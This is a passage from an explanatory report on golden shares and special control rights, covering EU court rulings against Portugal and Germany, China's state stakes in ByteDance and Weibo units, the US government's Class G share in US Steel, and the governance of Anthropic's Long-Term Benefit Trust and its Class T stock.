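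Szabados reports that the right to appoint board members moved from the law into Volkswagen's articles, along with the 80% majority requirement. The Commission complained that Germany should have had the articles changed too, but the court rejected that complaint as inadmissible and so never ruled on whether they were lawful. Two seats for Lower Saxony alone would be fewer than the three that general company law allowed, so a right in the articles is easier to defend than the old statutory one, provided that other shareholders could obtain the same right.

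### GALP: one seat with a veto

Portugal lost three golden-share cases in 2010 and 2011. At the electricity company EDP, the state could object to directors whom the shareholders had elected and appoint a replacement. The court rejected this power in 2010 (Gasteen, 2010, *Portugal's golden shares in EDP are unlawful*). In the case about GALP, an oil and gas company, a single board seat carried considerable power.

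The state held about 8% of GALP when the court heard the case. The company's Class A shares made up less than 5% of its capital but carried special rights, and nobody could become chair of the board without a majority of the Class A votes. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 10 November 2011* (2011) lists the decisions that needed both the chair's support and a two-thirds majority of the directors, including those on GALP's strategic plan, strategic partners, large disposals and basic management structure. By choosing the chair, the state could block many of the board's most important decisions.

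Portugal argued that its special rights in GALP had not harmed anyone, since investors from other member states already owned a large part of the company. The court replied that other investors might have stayed away. This makes a restriction very easy to establish, because the Commission does not have to find a single investor who decided against buying. The court may be right that such investors are hard to identify, but it never measured how much the rights reduced investment, and GALP's foreign shareholders were at least some evidence that the effect was small.

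Portugal also argued that it needed the rights to secure its energy supply, but it did not explain how choosing GALP's chair would keep oil and gas flowing in an emergency. Neither the law nor the articles set out when the state could use its rights, beyond a general reference to the national interest. Belgium had made the same argument and won because its decrees connected the minister's powers to particular assets, deadlines and threats.

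### Portugal Telecom: a veto and a ruling eight days apart

Most of these cases concerned powers that governments had hardly used, but Portugal used its golden shares in Portugal Telecom while the court was considering them. The company's articles dated from 1995, when the state still held 54.2% of the capital. The state later sold all its shares except 500 special ones, according to the European Court of Justice's *Das Halten von „golden shares“ an Portugal Telecom durch den portugiesischen Staat* (2010). The special shares gave it a veto over important decisions, including amendments to the articles, the appointment of some directors, and a competitor's purchase of more than 10% of the company.

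Portugal Telecom and the Spanish company Telefónica jointly owned a controlling interest in Vivo, the largest mobile phone company in Brazil. In 2010 Telefónica offered €7.15 billion for its partner's stake. Portugal Telecom's shareholders voted on the offer on 30 June, and about 74% were in favour, but the government used its 500 shares to block the sale.

On 8 July the court held that the shares gave Portugal more influence than the size of its investment justified, and that this was likely to discourage investors from other member states. Portugal had again relied on public security without explaining the threat, and had no criteria for when it could use its powers (Telecompaper's *EU court rules govt's golden shares in PT illegal*).

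The judgment did not cancel the veto of 30 June. In a case of this kind, the court declares that a member state has broken the treaty, and the state must then correct the breach. Connectivity Business noted that the court did not say whether its ruling applied to a veto the government had already cast. If Portugal kept the shares, the Commission could start another case that might lead to daily fines, according to RTTNews' *EU Court Rules Portuguese Government's Golden Share In Portugal Telecom Illegal*.

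The government said it respected the decision but would look for ways to comply that also protected the national interest. City AM's *PT's golden shares ruled illegal by EU* reported that some analysts took this to mean the government would seek concessions from Telefónica. Telefónica had already extended its offer to 16 July, and said the day before the ruling that it was still willing to look for a solution. Later that month it raised its price to €7.5 billion, and Portugal Telecom agreed to sell.

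The veto delayed the sale by about four weeks and may have helped raise the price by €350 million, or roughly 5%. Shareholders who had been willing to accept the lower offer benefited from the increase. But Telefónica badly wanted Vivo and might have paid more without a veto, so it is difficult to know how much the veto contributed.

The veto failed to keep Vivo in Portuguese hands. A golden share loses much of its bargaining power once the other side expects a court to strike it down, and after 8 July 2010 Telefónica knew that Portugal would have great difficulty defending another veto. At Britoil, by contrast, BP had to negotiate with a minister whose legal powers were not in dispute.

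### Investors from outside the union

The court was less consistent about which part of the treaty applied. The treaty protects both the free movement of capital and the freedom of establishment, which is the right to set up and run a business in another member state. The court relied mainly on free movement of capital in the three Portuguese cases. But in 2012 it relied only on freedom of establishment to reject a Greek rule that required approval for stakes above 20% in certain strategic companies.

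The choice matters because free movement of capital also protects investors from outside the EU, whereas freedom of establishment does not. If only freedom of establishment applies, a government might have to drop its veto against a Spanish buyer but could keep it against an American one. Szabados suggests that the rulings may be inconsistent simply because different groups of judges decided the cases. He also warns against overstating the importance of the inconsistency, because an outside investor can set up a company in a member state and buy through it.

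The rulings do not restrict governments outside the union, and some of those have since acquired golden shares of their own.

### Rights that private parties create for themselves

The court directed its reasoning at measures that a state had adopted for its own benefit, and it repeatedly asked whether the state had obtained something that ordinary company law did not offer to everyone. Its objection to special rights therefore does not seem to extend to foundations, even though the Carlsberg Foundation's voting majority surely discourages a foreign buyer at least as much as Lower Saxony's two seats did.

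In the Milan case, the court said it did not need to consider what would happen if the law gave all shareholders, including private ones, an identical right to appoint directors. It came closer to answering that question in the GALP case, where it said that a legislature may give minority shareholders a right to appoint directors, but that the right must then be "accessible to all shareholders" and not only to the state.

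So an appointment right that a private foundation obtains under rules open to every company should be safe. But this is an inference from cases about governments, and none of them decided the point. The 2013 Volkswagen ruling left it open because the court declined to examine the company's articles.

The GALP case also shows that a state cannot avoid the treaty by putting its rights in private documents. Portugal argued that the right to choose the chair was a private matter because it appeared in the company's articles and in a 2006 shareholder agreement, under which the bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos appointed the chair.

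The court examined who was responsible for these documents. The state was the bank's only shareholder. The articles dated from when the state held most of GALP's capital, and it could veto any amendment to them. Portugal's company code also barred companies from giving a class of shares the right to appoint directors, so the state had exempted itself from a rule that applied to everyone else. If a government set up a foundation, controlled it and gave it a golden share, the court would probably treat the share as the government's for the same reasons.

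A law that gave special appointment rights only to independent foundations would be harder to judge. Like Portugal's, it would depart from general company law, but the court objected to rights "for the sole benefit of the public authorities". Rights held by a foundation that the state did not control would not obviously fit that description, even though the state granted them.

Private parties must also follow their own country's company law, whatever the treaty allows. Unlike Delaware law, the Portuguese code in the GALP case prohibited a class of shares that appoints directors. But it let a company's articles require a majority of the votes of certain shares to approve the election of up to a third of the directors. A Portuguese founder could have given a foundation a veto over some of the board, but not the right to appoint most of it.

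The distinction between states and private owners is open to criticism, because a bidder who cannot win control is in the same position whether a state or a private owner blocks the bid. AEM's future investors could have read about Milan's rights before buying shares, just as Carlsberg's could read about the foundation's. The better argument for the distinction is that a government can pass a law exempting itself from company law and has political reasons to favour domestic owners. A private foundation has to persuade a founder or shareholders to give it control under the same rules as everyone else.

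## Golden shares in China and at US Steel since 2013

In November 2013, the leaders of China's Communist Party called for trials of "special management shares" in important state-owned media companies that were becoming commercial corporations. With such a share, the state could let a company raise private money and still have a decisive say over what it published. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, issued rules on online news that extended the idea to internet companies.

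British ministers kept golden shares in companies they were selling. China's large internet companies were mostly private from the start, so the state had to buy a stake first. In June 2025 the American government demanded a golden share in US Steel as a condition for letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker.

### ByteDance: 1% and one of three directors

ByteDance is the Chinese company that created the video app TikTok. Its main subsidiary in China, then called Beijing ByteDance Technology, is responsible for TikTok's Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and the news app Toutiao, according to the South China Morning Post. On 30 April 2021 the subsidiary sold a 1% stake to a company with three state owners. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) lists the owners as a fund that the CAC controls, the national broadcaster and the investment arm of Beijing's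 city government. The two sides had reportedly agreed on the stake in late 2019, according to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*.

The buyer paid 2 million yuan (about $309,000), according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price values the whole subsidiary at about $31 million, which is very little for a company with some of China's most popular apps. Neither side is likely to have seen the sale as an ordinary investment.

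The state investors also got the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. Business Insider reports that they chose Wu Shugang, a CAC official. According to The China Project, the Financial Times reported that Wu has a say over business strategy, but that could mean anything from one vote in three to a veto. No decision that he blocked or forced through seems to have become public.

TikTok told American senators in a 2022 letter that the subsidiary had needed the 1% stake to get a news licence in China, The Jakarta Post (2022) reported. At a congressional hearing in 2023, a lawmaker asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Communist Party had a golden share in ByteDance that gave it control over a board seat. Chew said this was incorrect and that the party had no voting rights in ByteDance.

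That answer is right about the parent company but leaves out the subsidiary. The founder, Zhang Yiming, controls the parent through super-voting shares, according to Osawa and Huang, and the 2021 deal gave the government no stake in TikTok (Euronews, 2021). But because the group's Chinese apps need the regulator's permission, the group has good reason to listen to the regulator about its other businesses too.

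The microblogging company Weibo has a similar arrangement. According to its Hong Kong listing document on HKEXnews, Weibo's internet licence and domain names belong to a Chinese affiliate called Weimeng. Four employees of Weibo and its parent, SINA, own 99% of Weimeng, and a company linked to the CAC's investment fund owns the other 1%. Foreign investors who buy Weibo's listed shares do not own Weimeng directly. This structure helps explain why the state buys into subsidiaries, since owning part of the licensed company gives it a stake in the business it regulates without the expense of a large holding in the listed company.

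The seat at ByteDance is only one of the state's means of control. In April 2018, three years before the sale, regulators ordered ByteDance to close its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi, and it obeyed. ByteDance also has an internal Communist Party committee, whose secretary was its editor-in-chief, according to Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate data. A director can learn about plans earlier than an outside regulator and can object before the company spends money on them. But because the state can also apply pressure in other ways, it is difficult to tell how much the seat itself has changed.

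### US Steel: a share for the president

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy US Steel in 2023. President Joe Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and Donald Trump had also promised during his campaign to block it. But on 13 June 2025, Trump issued an order that allowed the deal if the companies signed a national security agreement, according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025). They signed it with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Nippon Steel completed the purchase on 18 June for nearly $15 billion.

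The agreement required US Steel to issue one share of Class G preferred stock (the G stands for gold). The government cannot sell or transfer the share and gets no economic benefit from it, according to press reports cited by the law firm Cravath.

The US Steel golden share gives the president the right to appoint one director. The government can also approve two others, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). James Brower, a lawyer at the firm, called a direct appointment right for the federal government "extremely rare". A few earlier CFIUS agreements used similar arrangements.

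One director can be outvoted, so the vetoes in the company's charter matter more. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a hostile commentary, quotes the clause from the June 2025 version in full. US Steel needs written consent for each of these steps:

| Step that needs consent | When the veto ends |
|---|---|
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
| Reduce employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
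| Close, idle or sell any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
| Reduce, waive or delay the promised capital investments | No date in the clause |
| Change the company's name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home outside the United States | No date |
| Make a material purchase of an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | No date |
| Charge less than 85% of a benchmark price, on average over six months, for steel sold on the spot market | No date |
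| Take direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No date |
| Make material changes in where it gets raw materials and steel, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers | No date |
| Reject the government's recommendations on trade actions | No date |
| Amend or waive the charter, except as the security agreement allows | No date |

The rules on plants make exceptions for temporary idling and for events beyond the company's control.

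These vetoes reach much further into daily business than the British ones did. They cover factories, pay and prices, whereas the Jaguar share gave ministers no control over factories. If the benchmark averaged $800 a ton over six months, for example, US Steel could not sell at an average below $680 without permission. This rule protects rival steelmakers from a price war with a rich foreign owner, but US Steel's customers might have welcomed the lower prices.

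The drafting is also unusually thorough. The clause covers changes "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", so the company cannot use a merger to escape it. Any listed step taken without consent is void from the start, so a delay in challenging it would probably not protect it, although delay did protect the Moelis contract. There is no outside stockholder to bring a case like the one against Moelis, because Nippon Steel owns all the common stock and accepted the terms.

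### Who holds the vetoes, and for how long

The charter names Trump and requires consent from him or someone he designates while he is president. At any other time, consent must come from the agencies that monitor the security agreement, which are the Treasury and Commerce Departments, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* contrasts this with ordinary foreign investment agreements, which generally give such powers to agencies rather than a named person.

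The provision is strange for a company's charter, but its practical effect may be smaller than critics suggest, because a later president would choose the heads of both departments and could usually tell them what to do. The vetoes would also remain when Trump left office. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the share as "perpetual", although some of the most important vetoes have end dates.

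In November 2025, Trump wrote in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) that he held the share. He appointed David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, as its director, and designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department, to exercise the share's other powers. Each appointment lasts as long as the man works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

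In its summary of the agreement, which the law firm Weil quotes, US Steel promised an "independent director". Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but not of the government, which employs him. His duty as a director is to the company, so he could be in an awkward position if it wanted to do something the government opposed.

### Granite City

The government used the share within three months. In early September 2025 US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works, near St. Louis, but by 20 September it had reversed the decision. According to Transport Topics, the White House told reporters that the administration had blocked the plan with "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) credits The Wall Street Journal with the first report.

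Trump stopped US Steel from ending slab processing at the plant two months before he appointed Shapiro as a director, and he did so without a formal veto. It was unclear whether he had one, because the charter forbids the company to "close, idle or sell" the plant before June 2027 but permits temporary idling. US Steel might have argued that ending slab processing was temporary or fell short of idling, but it gave way, so no court had to decide.

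The company also had reasons outside the charter to avoid a quarrel with Trump. In June 2025 he had doubled the tariff on most imported steel to 50%, which protects American steelmakers from foreign competition. A company that benefits so much from the president's trade policy would probably hesitate to sue him over one plant.

Supporters can point to the restart of one of Granite City's two blast furnaces, which US Steel began preparing in December 2025. On 30 March 2026 the company announced that the furnace was working again. It had hired about 400 people, according to U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel Restarts Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2026). The company attributed the restart to customer demand and did not credit the golden share. The veto can stop US Steel from closing a plant, but it does not oblige the company to restart an idle furnace. But if the September plan had gone ahead, there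 might have been no working plant to expand.

### The union and the courts in 2026

The United Steelworkers union opposed both Nippon Steel's purchase and the golden share. It mainly worried that the company would move work to non-union plants, which the share does not prevent. In 2026 the union had to negotiate a new contract, and Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg Law, gives labour experts' views on how the share might affect the talks.

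Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, thought the golden share gave the union an advantage because the vetoes already provided some job protection that the union would normally have to bargain for. But he called the share "a wild card" under a president who does not consistently support unions. Other experts thought it might make the company more cautious about pay. If demand fell, US Steel would need permission to close plants or delay investments, leaving it fewer ways to save money.

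In November, US Steel and the United Steelworkers reached a tentative agreement covering more than 10,000 workers at 13 facilities. It includes $4.5 billion of capital investment at sites where the union represents workers, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). This investment directly addresses the problem the golden share had left open. The union obtained it through bargaining, and it is unclear whether the share helped.

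Consumers also sued over the purchase, claiming it would make products containing steel more expensive. A district court found they were too far removed from the steel market to bring the claim. Nippon Steel has urged an appeals court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Nippon Tells 9th Circ. Not To Revive US Steel Merger Case*. The dispute is about competition and prices, so a victory for the consumers might not settle whether the golden share is lawful.

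### National security, jobs and foreign investors

Trump's main argument for the share is national security. In his November letter, he declared that American security depends on US Steel's continued operation. Months earlier, Scott Lincicome, a trade expert quoted by Techdirt, had argued that the armed forces need very little American steel and get none of it from US Steel. He added that security experts in both the Biden administration and Trump's first one had seen no serious concerns about the purchase.

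A defender of the US Steel golden share could argue that a country needs spare steel capacity in case of a long war, regardless of who supplies its army in peacetime. That would justify a veto over closing plants, but a minimum price or a ban on moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh to another American city seems much harder to justify on those grounds.

The argument about jobs and investment is stronger. Biden had blocked the purchase, so without a golden share there may have been no sale. In June 2026 US Steel announced plans to invest up to $2.5 billion over three years at its Mon Valley Works in Pennsylvania, according to News On Japan's *Nippon Steel to Invest 400 Billion Yen in U.S. Steel Plant Expansion*. If the charter lists this investment, Nippon Steel cannot reduce or delay it without consent.

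A government that saves jobs at one plant does not have to count the jobs that may be lost elsewhere as a result. US Steel presumably wanted to process slabs at other plants because it was cheaper. The workers in Granite City knew what they could lose, but nobody could identify the people whom the savings might have helped. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress from Illinois, called the reversal a "hard-fought win", so this kind of pressure has supporters in both parties.

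Critics also worry that the share will discourage foreign buyers. Jim Secreto, a former Treasury and Commerce official, called it "both risky and unprecedented" and said that Americans would object if Beijing demanded something similar from an American investor (The Sun (Malaysia)). Some American politicians had already objected to China's golden shares. Months before the US government acquired the US Steel share, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a bill to remove companies with golden shares from American stock exchanges.

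Nippon Steel bought US Steel despite the golden share, so the terms were tolerable to one very determined buyer. They may have deterred others. When the European court ruled against Portugal's special rights in GALP, it presumed that such rights deterred investors, but nobody has measured this effect for US Steel.

### Hard to dilute, but without a fixed purpose

Dilution poses little risk to either government. US Steel's Class G rights belong to a single share and do not depend on a percentage, and the company cannot amend them without consent. The Chinese stake has less formal protection, since new shares could reduce it to less than 1%. But if ByteDance's subsidiary used a share issue to remove the regulator's director, it would still need a licence from the regulator. A private foundation has no comparable power outside the boardroom, so it depends much more on the wording of its rights.

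The same outside power makes a government an unreliable guardian of any particular mission. The Carlsberg Foundation's directors must follow a charter, and the Reuters trustees have five written principles. US Steel's charter lists the decisions that need consent but gives no standard for granting or refusing it. It also lacks the deadlines and the duty to give reasons that helped Belgium's golden shares survive in the European court. One president could veto the closure of old furnaces, and the next could allow it in return for cleaner ones. In China, Wu's employer is a censor whose instructions change with the party's priorities.

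The veto over closing Granite City ends in June 2027, about nineteen months before Trump's term does. US Steel's charter would then no longer require his consent to close the plant, but he would still have a great deal of influence over the tariff on its competitors' steel.

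## Anthropic's Class T stock as a private company, 2023 to mid-2026

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, gave a private mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to appoint most of its directors. The Trust's formal power comes from a special class of stock, Class T.

Anthropic raised billions of dollars as a private company without diluting the trust's right to appoint directors. People doubted the trust because the trustees were slow to fill their board seats and because a large enough group of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

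### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic's founders intended a similar arrangement from the beginning. The documents for a 2021 investment round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. The company then revised the design with outside lawyers and created Class T in 2023, when its Series C round closed.

Anthropic explained its reasons that September. Boards tend to put stockholders' financial interests first, because stockholders can remove or sue directors and companies often pay directors in stock. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining with a company, but the general public cannot. A factory's neighbours, for example, have no contract that sets a price for its pollution. Anthropic expected AI to pose much greater dangers to outsiders, including risks to national security and possibly to humanity, and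 thought the law had not yet adapted to them.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but the public cannot hold the directors of such a company to its purpose. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder whose only interest would be the purpose in the company's charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", in balance with the interests of investors and of the people the company affects.

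The company wanted the trust for rare decisions with very large consequences and did not expect the trustees to take part in everyday ones. It argued that profit and safety usually go together, because commercial success pays for research on the most advanced models. The trustees could, for instance, make sure that executives had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might then release a product first. Such a delay could cost investors a great deal, so the trust's record in ordinary years is weak evidence of how it would handle one of these rare decisions.

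### What the trustees can do

Morley and colleagues, who designed the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe Class T as a small number of shares with a very small financial claim. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to list its shares, describes the class as having no economic rights. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous author loops, the trust owned 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. The change did not affect the trust's right to elect and remove directors.

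The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law can serve an aim instead of beneficiaries. Most trusts look after property for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren. Five voting trustees run the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a Delaware trust institution handles some administrative duties.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. The trustees elect their own successors, as Reuters' trustees largely do, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

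A separate agreement lets the trustees ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions, including a transfer of most of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable AI model, as loops reports. Notice is much weaker than a veto, and under the charter in force in 2024, Anthropic had to give the trust only five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the total votes. If the trustees objected, they would have had only that time to persuade their directors to stop the deal, or to replace those directors.

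### Seats available and seats filled

The trust gained its seats in steps that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with simple governance, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an experimental design. In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. The charter set the final step, to three of five seats, for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) gives November 2024 as the date of that step.

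Anthropic's early fundraising had therefore brought the trust's majority forward by two and a half years, whereas each large share issue at Carlsberg threatened the foundation's control.

The trustees used these rights slowly:

| Period | Seats the trust could fill | Seats it had filled |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to July 2024 | 1 of 5 | None until May 2024, when Anthropic announced Jay Kreps |
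| July to November 2024 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 to January 2026 | 3 of 5 | 2 by the end of the period (Kreps and Reed Hastings) |
| October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 (Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan), with Kreps's seat vacant since May |

The news site Vox had reported that the trust would elect a director in the autumn of 2023, so Kreps, a software executive, joined the board about half a year late. The third seat took much longer to fill. In January 2026, fourteen months after the trust became entitled to appoint a majority of the board, its only appointees were still Kreps and Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

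The board then grew from five seats to seven. The trust went from three seats to four, and the holders of common stock went from one to two. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held the two common-stock seats. The remaining director, Yasmin Razavi, represented investors who held preferred stock. The larger board let both Amodeis stay while keeping the trust's majority of the seats.

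Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trust had not replaced him by early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. So if the two groups had disagreed about when to release a new model, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided the matter. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him.

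Even with three of the five board seats, the trust's directors could not always have made decisions alone. Under an earlier version of the charter, certain decisions could require the support of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. Three of five is 60%, so the trust's directors would have needed one more vote. An unpublished agreement with investors listed these decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether dismissing the chief executive was among them. The September 2026 charter no longer contains the rule, although the agreement may still give the investors' director some special powers.

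### What the delay says about independence

The slow appointments do not show that Anthropic obstructed the trust. The right to fill a seat does not oblige the trust to fill it by a certain day, and finding a qualified director without conflicts can take months. The trust was also short of trustees because Matheny had left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and it had replaced neither by June.

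Still, fourteen months is a long time to leave a majority unclaimed, especially in an industry changing as quickly as AI. The trustees were evidently content with a board they did not control. They may have thought management was doing well, or they may have deferred to it too readily. We cannot tell which from their appointments alone.

Turnover among the trustees is slightly more reassuring. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined the trust and that Bahl and Robinson had left (Anthropic 2026). Shah was then the only one of the first five trustees still serving, and so the only trustee the company's board had chosen directly. But the first trustees had picked their successors in consultation with the company, and a group chosen this way could easily stay friendly to management for years.

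### How stockholders could override the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make important changes to the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors agree to it, which was possible only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders approves it without the trustees' consent.

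The last of these is the override. Anthropic considered the trust an experiment and was not ready to recommend it to other companies. It wanted the trust to be hard to undo, but thought a new design would probably have flaws. So the supermajority required for an override would rise as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the figures in 2023. Stein-Perlman found them in the charter, which offered two alternative routes. Stockholders could win separate votes in three groups, or they could win a single vote of everyone with general voting rights. Votes belonging to Class T did not count in the single vote. The thresholds rose in November 2025, a year after the trust's final step:

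| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Single vote of all general voting stock | 75% | 85% |

The route with separate votes always needed the support of many founders. If the seven co-founders had equal holdings, for example, four could supply a majority, but it would take six to reach 75%. Outside investors could try to avoid the founders by using the single vote, but from November 2025 any group with more than 15% of the general votes could block them.

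Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest business partners, had invested billions of dollars in the company, but neither held voting shares. They therefore had no vote on whether the trust survived, even though the stock's price might have mattered more to them than to anyone.

Amending the trust's rights in the charter also required the support of 75% of the board, or four of the five directors. If the trust had filled all three of its seats, at least two of its appointees would have had to agree. In January 2026, with two appointees on the board, the other three directors needed the support of only one of them. The slow appointments therefore made the trust's rights easier to override, as well as weakening its control of the company.

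### The missing clause

In September 2026, as it prepared to list its shares, Anthropic amended its charter again. loops read the new version and found no provision that would let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T to convert into ordinary common stock, but only if the trust consented and a supermajority of several classes approved. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

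The September amendment may not have removed anything important. In 2024 Stein-Perlman had noticed clauses that seemed to keep Class T in place until the trust chose to convert it, and to prevent Anthropic from taking away the trust's powers in the meantime. These clauses were hard to reconcile with an override, and Stein-Perlman suspected a misreading.

The reading may have been right. In Delaware, a class of stock generally has to approve changes to its own special rights, so even a large majority of the other stockholders could not normally delete the trust's seats alone. They would also need the trust's consent or a way to proceed without it. The trust agreement could provide for this, perhaps by letting stockholders dissolve the trust or replace its trustees. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts all used the same amendment process,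 which fits this explanation.

If so, anyone could order the charter from Delaware and read the percentages, but not the document that gave them force. The charter also mentions a voting agreement that the trust seems to have joined. That agreement is unpublished too, and loops points out that it might restrict whom the trust can appoint, though nothing public shows that it does.

The trust contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but this is a poor substitute for the agreement that defines the trustees' powers. On 22 October 2026, when Anthropic was already meeting potential investors, the trust's terms were still undisclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Anthropic filed its registration statement four days later, and its listing in November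 brought new classes of stock and new rules.

### Is the trust powerless?

Before seeing the charter, Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked. If a few large investors could assemble a supermajority, they might never have to use it, because trustees who feared losing their powers would avoid a confrontation. Anthropic could have answered the criticism by publishing the percentages, and Stein-Perlman took its silence as a sign that the percentages would look bad. Stein-Perlman did not argue that the trust should have as much power as possible.

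Readers challenged this in the comments. One called "powerless" a huge overstatement, since a body can have real powers that law and politics limit. An American president, for example, has real power even though Congress can override a veto. On this view, the trust would be powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for instance by a simple majority vote, and Anthropic's public statements already seemed to rule that out.

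The discussion turned to OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Stein-Perlman's critic said the dismissal might have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, and pointed out that prediction markets had for a time given Altman's return low odds. Another commenter answered that market prices reflected only what traders knew, and that the board might have been certain to lose because of facts about its partners and staff that outsiders could not see. This good objection also applies to Anthropic, because outsiders cannot tell from the percentages in a charter whether employees would resign or investors would withhold money if the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive.

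Another commenter suggested that Anthropic might be hiding the trust's strength because investors who had watched the events at OpenAI would not like to learn that five people with no money in the company could cause something similar. That is possible, but the largest investors had presumably seen the terms before they invested, so secrecy would have reassured mainly those with less at stake.

Stein-Perlman was also worried that the company, and groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement in court. A fairly ordinary explanation is that a purpose trust, unlike a normal trust, has no beneficiaries who can sue trustees for breaking its rules, so somebody else needs that right. The holding period may be meant to keep out investors who buy stock just to attack the trust. Stein-Perlman later reported hearing from an independent person that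 the right was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its rules, but had not verified this.

After studying the thresholds and trying to work out who held which shares, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". The request to publish the trust agreement still stood, and it had been the strongest part of the criticism from the start.

### The case for letting investors overrule the trustees

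Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, go further and argue that the arrangement is workable because of the override. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes their paper and interviews Fried. Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission.

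In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand there. It later separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the group.

Fried thinks that trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid such fights. Trustees can push the company in a certain direction, he said, "but they can't go too far". He concedes that nobody has tested this at Anthropic, and that even trustees who behave well add a layer of approval that could slow a fast-moving business.

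The Ben & Jerry's example supports part of the argument, because the directors faced no formal override and Unilever found another way around them. But it also shows that an owner with enough reason and resources may defeat a mission body whatever the documents provide, so it is unclear whether an override would have served the mission better.

Gioino reports that only three for-profit companies have ever had mission guardians who could overrule investors, the third being OpenAI. That count seems too low, since the Carlsberg Foundation has been able to outvote Carlsberg's other investors for most of its history. But the foundation owns a large part of the company, so it loses money when the company does. Investors have a better reason to want protection from Anthropic's trustees, who have no such stake.

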